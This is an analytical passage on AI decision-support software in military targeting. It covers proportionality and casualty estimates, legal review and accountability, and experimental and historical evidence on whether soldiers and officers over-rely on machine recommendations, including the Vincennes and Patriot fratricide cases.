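| Next door | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Across the road | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| On the corner | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Total | 12 | | 3.4 |

The possible outcomes vary widely around the average of 3.4 deaths. There is a 36% chance that all three houses stay up and nobody dies, and a 10% chance that the two nearest houses both collapse and at least ten people die. The estimate also depends on who is at home. It falls to 1.4 if the family next door left yesterday, and rises to 6.4 if relatives have moved in and the house now holds ten people. A good program would show this range rather than just "3".

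Software can also compare ways of attacking. Suppose a smaller bomb would be just as certain to destroy the ammunition and would lower the three chances of collapse to 20%, 5% and zero. Expected deaths would fall to 1.1. The smaller bomb is clearly better, whatever value is placed on a life, and the duty of precaution requires the commander to use it if it is available.

The remaining question is whether 1.1 expected deaths are excessive in relation to the military gain from destroying this ammunition. That gain may be large if the mortars are shelling a town every night, or almost nothing if the unit is about to withdraw and leave the ammunition behind. A program might help to estimate how many shells are in the house and when the unit will leave, but it has no common measure for comparing the military gain with the deaths of the people next door.

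Someone could program a limit of five expected civilian deaths for a strike on an ammunition store, and the program could then label every such strike "proportionate" or "disproportionate". But the person who chose five would have made the valuation, possibly months earlier and without knowing whether this unit was about to leave. The proportionality rule concerns the advantage of the particular attack, so a commander can't simply adopt a value that someone set for ammunition stores in general.

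DiNapoli thinks AI may come to outperform people at important parts of distinction and proportionality, since it can consider more factors and never gets tired. But he limits this claim to evaluating data within parameters that humans have set, so people would still decide how to weigh a military advantage against a life.

### Do the numbers displace the judgement?

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey worries that commanders will stop making that choice. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) starts with a practice older than the current AI tools. Some armed forces use a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may authorise a strike without asking a higher authority. The United States and its allies used such values in their campaign against Islamic State. Dorsey thinks a fixed number encourages officers to treat a contextual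 judgement as a calculation and to see civilians as data points.

AI tools can produce casualty estimates much faster and for many more targets, and these estimates look like optimised answers. Dorsey expects anchoring, deference and loss of skill to affect proportionality judgements too. For example, an estimate that appears while planners are choosing a weapon may still anchor the commander when he approves the strike. In her view, a human may then only be approving a result that the numbers have already determined.

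Commanders already use collateral damage estimates, and most people would think worse of a commander who bombed a street without one. The proportionality rule concerns *expected* harm, so a commander has to predict it. If he doesn't use the software's figure, he must rely on a guess, which can anchor his judgement just as strongly. A cutoff value for estimated harm determines who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. A strike below the cutoff can therefore still be unlawful, while one above it may be lawful but need a general's approval.

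This reply shows that an estimate and a judgement can go together, but Dorsey worries that people under pressure will confuse them. Suppose the cutoff is five and the estimate is 3.4. The officer is authorised to decide, but treating the strike as already decided may be safest for his career. He still has to ask whether the ammunition is worth it, but the procedure may not prompt him to. Dorsey does not measure how often this happens, so her paper establishes only that the risk is plausible.

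She also overstates one limit of the software when she claims its data processing leaves no room for uncertainty or incomplete intelligence. A program can report a range of 1.4 to 6.4 deaths, which may reflect the uncertainty better than a confident officer's estimate would. Her argument about valuation is much stronger, because a better estimate of deaths can't replace the commander's view of what the attack is for.

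### Does the software need a legal review?

Article 36 of the protocol applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A new missile clearly needs such a review, but it is disputed whether a program that only recommends targets is a means or method of warfare.

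The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues that some of this software should undergo review. As Trabucco and Larsen summarise her position, she asks four questions:

- Could the system undermine the state's compliance with the law of war?
- Is it integral to military decisions?
- Does it provide intelligence that a commander can act on, rather than simply present information?
- Is it intended to contribute to harm on the battlefield, directly or indirectly, and capable of doing so?

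A program that nominates people for attack meets all four criteria, while an aircraft's fuel calculator probably doesn't. Kropyva, the Ukrainian artillery calculator, is a borderline case. Its output contributes directly to harm, but it doesn't classify people or interpret a scene, so it is less likely to lead its users to break the law.

Trabucco and Larsen reply that any new system already goes through demanding tests before a military buys it, and that these tests can address many of Klonowska's concerns. They suggest that states could add a legal review designed for AI that is not a weapon. They accept that the software may receive less legal scrutiny without a formal weapons review, and that much of the buying process is hidden from the public.

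Ordinary testing can miss errors in how a program's categories are defined. Suppose that developers teach a program to find "members of an armed group" and include the group's cooks, accountants and teachers in the examples. The program may find them with 99% accuracy and pass every technical test. But some of them may be civilians whom no one may lawfully attack, and a lawyer would have to examine the definition to notice. This is a good reason to have a legal review, whatever a state calls it. The review would not settle whether a particular strike is lawful, since that depends on what the commander does with the list.

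The United States reviews new weapons as a matter of policy and doesn't accept that international law obliges it to review new means and methods of warfare. DiNapoli describes three systems that the US Army tested in 2020. TITAN combined data from many sensors, Prometheus recognised threats in those data and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched the targets with weapons. Together they covered most of the steps between detecting a target and firing at it. But according to the army lawyer Michael Meier, none of them is a weapon system, so none falls under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Meier also thinks that such systems would never get a weapons review, and has asked whether the United States should extend its legal reviews to them.

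### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Small Wars Journal describes a case in which software mistakes a hospital for a command centre and recommends an attack. The commander, under time pressure, accepts the recommendation because the system rates the identification as almost certain. The analyst who validated the target couldn't examine the millions of data points behind the recommendation. The developer wrote the program months or years earlier and knew nothing about this hospital. Each of the three can plausibly argue that somebody else should have caught the mistake.

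DiNapoli tries to assign responsibility by finding where the error arose. In his example, a commander tells a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If several men in the area matched the description, or if the real target had no hat, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly at fault. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the designers and testers may be responsible. If the drone could never tell blue from yellow and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained its users may be at fault. Investigators can draw these distinctions only if the system kept records.

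This is a sensible way to find out who did their job badly, but a criminal conviction requires more. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, launching a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker acts intentionally and knows that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive". The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the statute makes this a crime only in international armed conflicts.

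In the ammunition store example, if the commander believed the program's report that the neighbouring houses were empty, he did not know that the attack would kill twelve people. He may have broken the duty to verify, but he probably hasn't committed this crime. If the program showed twelve people and he bombed the houses to destroy two crates of ammunition, the case against him is much stronger. A commander who had heard that the program often misses people indoors and chose not to ask falls between these two cases. In Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, but the wording of the Rome Statute makes it harder to convict someone who only took a risk.

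A commander who follows a wrong recommendation can thus avoid conviction because he lacked the necessary knowledge, but he still has legal duties. Trabucco and Larsen conclude that an Israeli commander could not escape culpability by blaming a recommendation from Gospel, since officers still authorise each target and must verify it. The operator who carries out the attack also has duties, and a gunner who can see a man surrendering must hold fire however the system has labelled him. Developers are harder to prosecute for a particular strike because they usually know nothing about it.

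The state is the easiest party to hold responsible in law. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules. Nobody needs to prove that an individual had criminal intent. However, if everyone involved acted reasonably on the information available, there may have been no breach, even though people were killed.

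Blame can also fall on the people closest to the accident. DiNapoli cites the 2017 collision between the US destroyer *John S. McCain* and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy charged the ship's captain and a chief petty officer. Safety investigators later found that the design of a new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody responsible for developing or installing it faced any known consequences. A gunner who makes an error while using a badly designed screen has reason to expect similar treatment.

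### A military lawyer's case for control

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to require meaningful human control whenever AI helps to develop, select or attack targets. He would drop the phrase "human in the loop" because it sets no standard for what the human must contribute. He considers human control generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape a system's outcomes. People can exercise this control when they design and test, operate, or supervise the system. If they are less involved at one stage, they must be more involved at another.

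The definition doesn't require anyone to repeat the machine's analysis. DiNapoli compares this to a conductor, who controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. He argues that the United States already applies most of this standard through its testing, training and oversight, although its diplomats reject the phrase "meaningful human control". Openly adopting the standard would extend it to targeting software that the current directive doesn't cover.

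He wants a human involved mainly because he thinks someone on one side of a war must recognise the humanity of the people on the other. This reason is unusual for a lawyer because it does not depend on compliance with existing law. He imagines an armed drone that follows a group of enemy fighters through a crowded street, waits until they turn into a quieter one, and then fires, killing them and several civilians. The attack is lawful in his account, but one block further on the group would have reached a clearing with no civilians, and he asks whether a human would have waited.

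The example is less clear than he suggests. If the drone could have waited without losing the fighters, the duty to take feasible precautions arguably required it to wait, and its program applied the law badly. If waiting carried a real risk that they would escape, the law may have allowed the shot, and a human pilot might have taken it too. A pilot's mercy would then make a difference only if the pilot was willing to accept that risk.

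DiNapoli's reason for human involvement also requires more than his definition does. Good testing could satisfy much of the definition long before an attack, but the ICRC, which he cites, has doubted whether control during development and deployment can make up for a lack of control when a weapon selects a target. If the purpose is to let one person recognise another, somebody has to be paying attention at the time of the attack, because a tester who approved the "rifle" label two years earlier can't notice that a particular man has slung his rifle and is walking home.

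## Do people defer to a machine's recommendation? The experiments

A commander is legally expected to verify a program's output, and DiNapoli's argument for human involvement requires somebody to be paying attention at the time of the attack. Both depend on people still checking for themselves after a machine has given an answer. Many critics of decision support doubt that people do, usually citing automation bias, or over-reliance on the machine.

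Much of the older evidence for automation bias comes from civilian work. *Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2010 review that found it in both medicine and aviation. Five recent experiments used military tasks, and four of them tested soldiers, pilots or officer cadets. Overall, the experiments found less deference than the critics expect, but most of them measured something slightly different from automation bias.

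### Changing an answer after advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of the five, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China included only city dwellers.

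Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an enemy. The answer depended on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did five easier rounds and then five harder ones. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and some of the features were partly or completely hidden. They then saw advice from a "team member" and could change their answer.

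Participants received advice from a randomly chosen adviser, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, that either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Whether the advice was right or wrong was also random. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time, those with somewhat higher scores 25%, and those with the highest scores 16%. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern because they expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overrate it, and people who know a lot to recognise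 its limits.

The 16% figure warrants some caution because the regression coefficients imply that it corresponds to an index score of 1. Nobody scored above about 0.9, where the same formula gives roughly 19%. Three quarters of the participants scored below 0.32, so the falling part of the curve depends on a small minority. The other influences were modest too. Harder rounds raised switching to AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than 2 points.

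A bigger difficulty is that Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so switching in their study is not the same as automation bias. Their participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training.

The adviser too was no better than a coin toss, because the researchers had made its advice right only half the time. Any reliance on it was therefore too much by the strict definition, but the participants had little chance of finding this out. Since the advice was random, it contradicted their first answer in about half the rounds. If nearly all the switches were towards the advice, people switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of those rounds.

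### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The director of a compulsory course in international relations emailed 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

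This time they looked at errors as well as switching. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to get the right answer. They counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting correct AI advice as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
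| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (statistical model) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The table gives two rates for the same error because they have different denominators. The 3.9% is a share of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was correct and nobody could have made this error. The 8.3% comes from a model that includes only the rounds with wrong advice, about half of the total, and adjusts for differences between the groups, such as sex, age and skill in the practice rounds. Without that adjustment, the rate is 7.8% (20 errors in 258 rounds). The higher figures better measure how often people follow a machine that is wrong.

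The 44.4% is harder to interpret. If about 258 rounds had correct advice, the cadets failed to follow it in 229 of them, or 89%. They can hardly have distrusted the AI that much, so the figure probably includes rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. The sample size supports this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 rounds, close to the 516 in the table. If the researchers had counted only disagreements, there would have been about half as many.

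The cadets' practice rounds, of which they got 77% right, still allow a rough estimate of real aversion. If their first answers in the easier rounds were equally good, they were wrong at first in about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice, and accepted the correction in about 29. They were right at first in about 199 of the rounds with wrong advice, and gave up their correct answer in 20. So they accepted about half of the corrections they needed and gave up about a tenth of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, which is close to the invented values for the soldier in the earlier team-accuracy example. The same calculation implies that the civilians accepted wrong advice more often than correct advice, which is odd, so the estimate is only a rough guide. But it suggests that refusing good advice was a real problem for the cadets, though a smaller one than 44.4% implies.

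### Did training protect the cadets?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets less prone to follow wrong advice, but accept that they can't prove this. The difference itself is fairly secure, since the statistical model put the odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice at about 39% of a civilian's odds (95% confidence interval roughly 19% to 81%).

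The difference could have several other causes. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because identifying aircraft doesn't require technical knowledge, but they acknowledge that it probably explains part of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. The civilians also came from nine countries. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, so the civilians had more reason to take advice from any source. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

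The cadets' background in AI did not predict their errors either. If knowledge of AI were the main protection, cadets with more of it should have followed wrong advice less often. But the statistical model included only a linear effect, so it could have missed a curved relationship like the one in the 2022 survey. The cadets may also have benefited from general training in decision-making, or West Point may select people who stick to their answers.

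The best evidence that the cadets' trust was well calibrated is how they reacted to the adviser's description. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when it was still in training. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. For the cadets it made no significant difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the contrasts are more dependable than the levels.)

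The cadets responded to a claim about testing that they could not check. The adviser described as "extensively tested" was right no more often than the other. Officers should care whether a tool has passed its tests, but these cadets might respond the same way to an unverified claim in a supplier's brochure.

### A human adviser or a machine

In the aircraft task, participants compared advice with their own judgement, whereas Marchand and colleagues asked military aircrew to choose between two advisers. Their participants, all men, were 37 student pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46, from fighter squadrons.

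The setting was close air support, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops. In each of 64 trials, the participant read a description of the target and saw two satellite images of different places. One image came from a controller, a soldier who guides the aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A gauge showed each source's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The participant had five seconds to click on the image that he thought showed the target. The researchers had paired the images so that neither was the more obvious choice, so the participant had to rely mainly on the source and its reliability.

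This table shows how often the participants chose the human controller's image:

| | Student pilots | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Controller more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Equally reliable | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both groups usually chose the more reliable source, and the operational aircrew did so more consistently. When the sources were equally reliable, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the human. The students' preference for the human could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), and so could the difference between the two groups (p = 0.08). Marchand and colleagues had expected the operational aircrew, who were older, to prefer the machine, because some earlier studies had found that older and more experienced people favoured automated aids.

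The preference for the human led to worse choices when the AI was more reliable. If exactly one of the two images shows the target, the AI is right 90% of the time and the controller 70%, and their mistakes are independent, then the AI's image is the right one about 79% of the time. But operational aircrew chose the controller in 28% of the trials where the AI was more reliable, while they chose the AI in only 11% of the trials where the controller was more reliable. Participants chose a more reliable AI more often when the gap in reliability was wide, whereas they chose a more reliable controller just as often when the gap was narrow.

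However, this is a weak test of whether pilots use AI badly. The gauge was only a number on a slide, and nobody saw either source succeed or fail. An experienced pilot knows that a controller can see the ground and answer questions, and may reasonably give the controller's advice more weight than a gauge. The experiment measured which adviser people preferred. It couldn't count mistakes, because no image was the correct answer, and it couldn't separate the effects of age and experience.

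### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, is the study closest to testing a headquarters tool. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used for military targeting, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project outline in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence about targets from either AI or human analysts. The researchers left open which source people would trust more.

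*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

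The result matters because critics of Israel's targeting software have often assumed the reverse. Shereshevsky complains that scholars repeat this assumption so much that it could become conventional wisdom before anyone tests it. He also calls for caution about his own findings, which come from a single study with clear limitations. His summary and the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) give the direction of the effects but not their size. A gap of two percentage points in approvals would matter much less in practice than a gap of twenty.

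The comparison with human analysts also limits the conclusion, because an officer can trust software less than he trusts human analysts and still rely on it too much. Suppose he approves 90 of every 100 strikes that human analysts propose and 80 of every 100 that the software proposes. If 30 of the software's 100 proposals are wrong, he has approved at least ten wrong strikes. To rule out over-reliance, one would need to know how often the software's proposals were wrong and whether the participants approved the wrong ones.

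It is also uncertain whether closing the gap is an improvement. According to the abstract, explanatory features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations, which would be a good result in itself. But if the gap closed because people approved more of the software's strikes, whether they decided better depends on which additional strikes they approved. An explanation could help an officer recognise a sound target, or just make him more comfortable approving a doubtful one.

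### Labels that made no detectable difference

Unlike the Israeli participants, the gunner in the invented case can see the person he may shoot. Dobos and colleagues tested this situation in August and September 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, aimed a crosshair with a mouse, and either shot the person in the clip or let the clip run out. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none.

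The clips came in two series. In one, a person in military or civilian clothes left a cabin with a rifle or a camera and approached a friendly soldier. In the other, a man or a woman with a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The researchers analysed the higher-resolution and lower-resolution clips in each series separately, which gave four sets of results. Labels had no statistically significant effect on correct decisions in any of them.

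The study may have been too small to detect a real effect of correct labels. In the sharper clips of the cabin series, the average decision was correct about 70% of the time. Compared with that average, the estimated effect of correct labels was 0.00 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a correct decision), with a standard error of 0.21. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.41 to +0.41, so correct labels could have lowered the share of correct decisions to as little as 61% or raised it to as much as 78%.

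The comparison between correct and incorrect labels is even less precise. The article doesn't give all the figures needed, but they can be estimated by assuming that each type of label was equally common. If cadets were right 70% of the time with incorrect labels, they could have been right from about 57% to 85% of the time with correct ones. The experiment therefore can't rule out an increase from 70% to 80%, which would make an army want to buy the tool, or a drop to 60%, which would make it want to ban the tool.

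In the series with the phone, the model puts the cadets' average at about 95% correct, which left little room for labels to help. In the cabin series, the article's coefficients imply that the cadets made the right decision in about 93% of the sharper clips with a rifle but in only about 29% of those with a camera, a result its discussion barely mentions. The right decision in the camera clips was to hold fire, so the cadets shot about seven in ten of the people holding cameras in the sharper clips and more than eight in ten in the blurrier ones. This may be because a person lifting a camera looks much like a person taking aim.

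If these estimates are right, a correct label could have helped the cadets most on the camera clips, but they seem to have made little use of it there. Dobos and colleagues think that people trust what they see for themselves over second-hand information. The results fit this explanation, but it is not reassuring, because people were so often wrong about what they saw.

In the blurrier clips of the cabin series, cadets seemed to do worse without labels (−0.55, standard error 0.31), which is the one hint that labels mattered when the picture was poor. But in the same estimates they did slightly better with incorrect labels than with correct ones, which is hard to explain except as chance.

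The instructions may also have affected the result, because the researchers told participants beforehand that the labels could be inaccurate or misleading. Some cadets may have decided from the start to ignore the labels, which is reasonable when a tool is unfamiliar and its error rate is unknown. A gunner who has used software for months, found it usually right, and has a commander who recommends it might behave differently.

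### What soldiers say about trusting AI

Attitude surveys are easier to run than experiments, but they may not predict what people do. Kahn and colleagues asked their cadets and civilians seven questions about AI, and the cadets were more enthusiastic in some ways. Agreement that AI has many beneficial applications exceeded disagreement by 88 percentage points among the cadets and 73 among the civilians. The cadets also found AI more exciting and were much less likely to call it sinister.

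The cadets, however, were more sceptical about its performance. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 7 points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. The cadets also worried more about the dangers of AI. Kahn and colleagues describe similar results from earlier surveys of the American military by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, in which respondents trusted AI in theory but held conservative views on how to use and oversee it.

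These answers fit with the cadets' reluctance to follow wrong advice, but other results weaken the connection. When the researchers combined the answers into a single trust score from 0 to 1, cadets and civilians scored almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59. In the model of errors, people's beliefs about AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. An armed force that wants to know whether its officers defer to software will therefore learn little by asking them whether they trust it. The planted errors described earlier would be a better test.

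### Why the results differ

The five experiments' results differ mainly on how people treat a machine compared with a human. Participants in the aircraft task treated the two much the same. The French aircrew and the Israeli personnel preferred the human.

| Study | Source of the advice | What the person could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | AI or human analyst | A partly hidden aircraft | Switching to AI advice varied with background in AI |
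| Kahn and colleagues | AI or human analyst | The same | Cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as civilians |
| Marchand and colleagues | AI and human controller together | Two images with no obvious answer | Operational aircrew preferred the human at equal reliability |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Software or human intelligence officers | The intelligence supplied, in more or less detail | Fewer approvals for the software, until people had more detail |
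| Dobos and colleagues | Labels or no labels | Video of the person | No detectable effect |

One likely reason is that the decisions had different consequences. Participants in the aircraft task only had to name the aircraft, while those in the French and Israeli experiments chose or approved a target. The Israeli result is the best evidence that consequences matter, because the preference for humans grew when more people would be harmed. It also agrees with earlier research, summarised by Horowitz and Kahn, in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. But the evidence on risk is mixed. In a 2012 experiment cited by Marchand and colleagues, 40 people from an air base chose the automated aid more often as the risk increased.

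The task given to the machine probably also affects how much people defer to it. People expect a computer to be good at matching a wing shape to a guide, but not at judging whether an intelligence report justifies a strike. Officers are used to hearing that judgement from colleagues they can question. None of the five experiments varied the task while keeping everything else the same, so this remains a guess.

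Whether people can see the evidence for themselves also seems to matter. The Australian cadets had video of the person in front of them and paid little attention to the labels. The Israeli participants relied on intelligence prepared by another person or a machine, and the source affected their decisions until they had more details. A gunner may therefore ignore a label even when it could save someone. A commander who receives a name from a list has no picture to judge from, so the source of the recommendation is likely to matter more to him.

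Errors had little consequence for participants in any of these experiments. The West Point cadets earned their bonus for finishing the survey, regardless of their answers. A French pilot who clicked on the wrong image lost nothing, and an Australian cadet who shot a man holding a camera moved on to the next clip. People who know that nobody will die might take less care than they would in combat. They might also find it easier to reject a machine's advice, because no commander will ask them to explain the decision. Time limits of five to ten seconds created some pressure in three of the experiments, but nobody was in danger, exhausted or responsible for a patrol.

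The participants were also new to the tool. They used it for ten rounds, a dozen clips or 64 choices, and in the aircraft task its advice was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier research finding that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Over-reliance may therefore develop slowly, as a good tool gives its user fewer reasons to check it, and a 12-minute survey can't show this. A soldier who has seen 500 correct labels might accept the next one without looking, even if he would have rejected the same label on his first day.

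Three of the experiments also relied wholly or partly on people at the start of their careers. The West Point and Australian studies tested cadets, and half of the French sample were students. Kahn and colleagues would like the experiment repeated with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid-career officers. These groups include many of the people who operate such systems and approve strikes, and the difference between the two French groups suggests that more experienced personnel may not behave like cadets.

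Finally, the aircraft experiments measured only responses to a machine's advice. In the rounds without advice, the first answer was final, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which a user misses something because the software raised no alert. The Australian clips don't measure these errors either. In the clips without labels, no software appeared to be running, so the cadets could not have been relying on it to alert them. A gunner whose screen has correctly labelled every rifle all morning may be relying on it when someone walks into view with a rifle and no box appears.

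## What combat pressure does to reliance on machines

Nobody in those experiments was in danger, so accident investigations give a better idea of how people use machines when they think an attack is coming. Some of the most detailed investigations concern air defence, where the equipment records much of what it detects. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

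*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues that the Army organised and trained its Patriot crews to favour the system's decisions, while the Navy favoured human decisions on ships with Aegis, the combat system that linked the *Vincennes*'s radar, computers and weapons. On this reading, the Patriot crews trusted their system when it was wrong, while the *Vincennes* crew ignored correct information from Aegis. The records largely support the account of the Patriot crews, but events on the *Vincennes* were more complicated.

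### The last seven minutes of Flight 655

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The airliner's normal route led towards the ship. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from testimony and the ship's data tapes and logs. In this table, time zero is when Captain Rogers turned the firing key.

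| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| About −7 min | Aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | Marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| About −4 min | About 6,200 feet, climbing | Reported an F-14 fighter and put that label on a large screen |
| About −3 min | About 7,000 feet, climbing | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
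| About −2 min | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Held fire at 20 miles and repeated the warnings |
| −20 sec | Over 11,000 feet, climbing | Began to tell the captain that it was descending |
| 0 | About 12,400 feet, climbing | Turned the key |
| +38 sec | 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

Armed forces check an aircraft's identity with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which sends an electronic query that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner replied throughout with a Mode III code, which any aircraft can send. But the sailor who supervised identification also saw a Mode II code on a separate indicator. US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, so he announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The investigators think the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had to adjust the indicator's range setting by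 hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, whose console would have shown a steady climb. Fogarty's team suggested that he confused altitude with range, which was falling, or that he read out ranges and his listeners took them for altitudes. Three other crew members supported him, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently. Several people later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, a figure that appears on the tapes 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the airliner fell towards the sea.

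The Naval History and Heritage Command offers another explanation in *The Fog of War*. The system had given the airliner a new track number, and the old one, 4474, had passed to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 data partly support this, since an operator called up 4474 for five seconds when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. But Fogarty's team found no crossed tracks on the data link between ships, and the system dropped 4474 about 40 seconds later. Reports of a descent continued until launch, so a mix-up over track numbers may have started the mistake but can't fully explain it.

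The mistake also shaped the first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor.

### What Aegis did and did not show

The official investigation contradicts Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, who write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim in their West Point study. In his review, Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", which remained a matter for human judgement.

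The system had recorded a Mode III code, a steady climb, a speed of about 380 knots and a position inside a civil air corridor, all of which fitted an airliner. But Crowe pointed out that an attacker could also send a Mode III code or hide in a corridor, and in his view no sensor clearly showed that the aircraft was not an F-14. The large screen showed "F-14" because a crew member had entered it, and nothing on the ship displayed the word "airliner".

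Still, the machine's data were better than the crew's reports. Fogarty's team thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system. The system's design made that difficult, because the large screens could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console, and Rogers usually left those read-outs to operators he considered better trained to use them. The tapes did not record what he or his air-warfare adviser called up on their own consoles. Rogers may never have looked at the correct altitude, so we cannot conclude that he rejected it.

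The report of an F-14 began when the operator attributed a reading on an electronic indicator to the wrong aircraft. The crew therefore relied too much on one instrument and too little on another, so the case is only partly an example of algorithm aversion.

A clearer case of misplaced trust in Aegis occurred on the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, which was tracking the same aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the frigate's captain concluded that the aircraft was an airliner but did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the *Vincennes*'s radar gave a better picture than his own. The 1988 investigation records only that he judged the aircraft no threat. If the later account is right, his trust in another ship's radar removed a useful independent check.

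### The Tornado and the F/A-18

An RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the screen indicated a missile coming straight at the battery's crew. With about a minute to decide, the crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, got no reply and fired.

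The computer followed its rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles, but the rules were too broad. They covered many types from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to use, and a Tornado descending to land matched them. A reply from the aircraft's encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system would have prevented the computer from classifying it as a missile. The inquiry concluded that the IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

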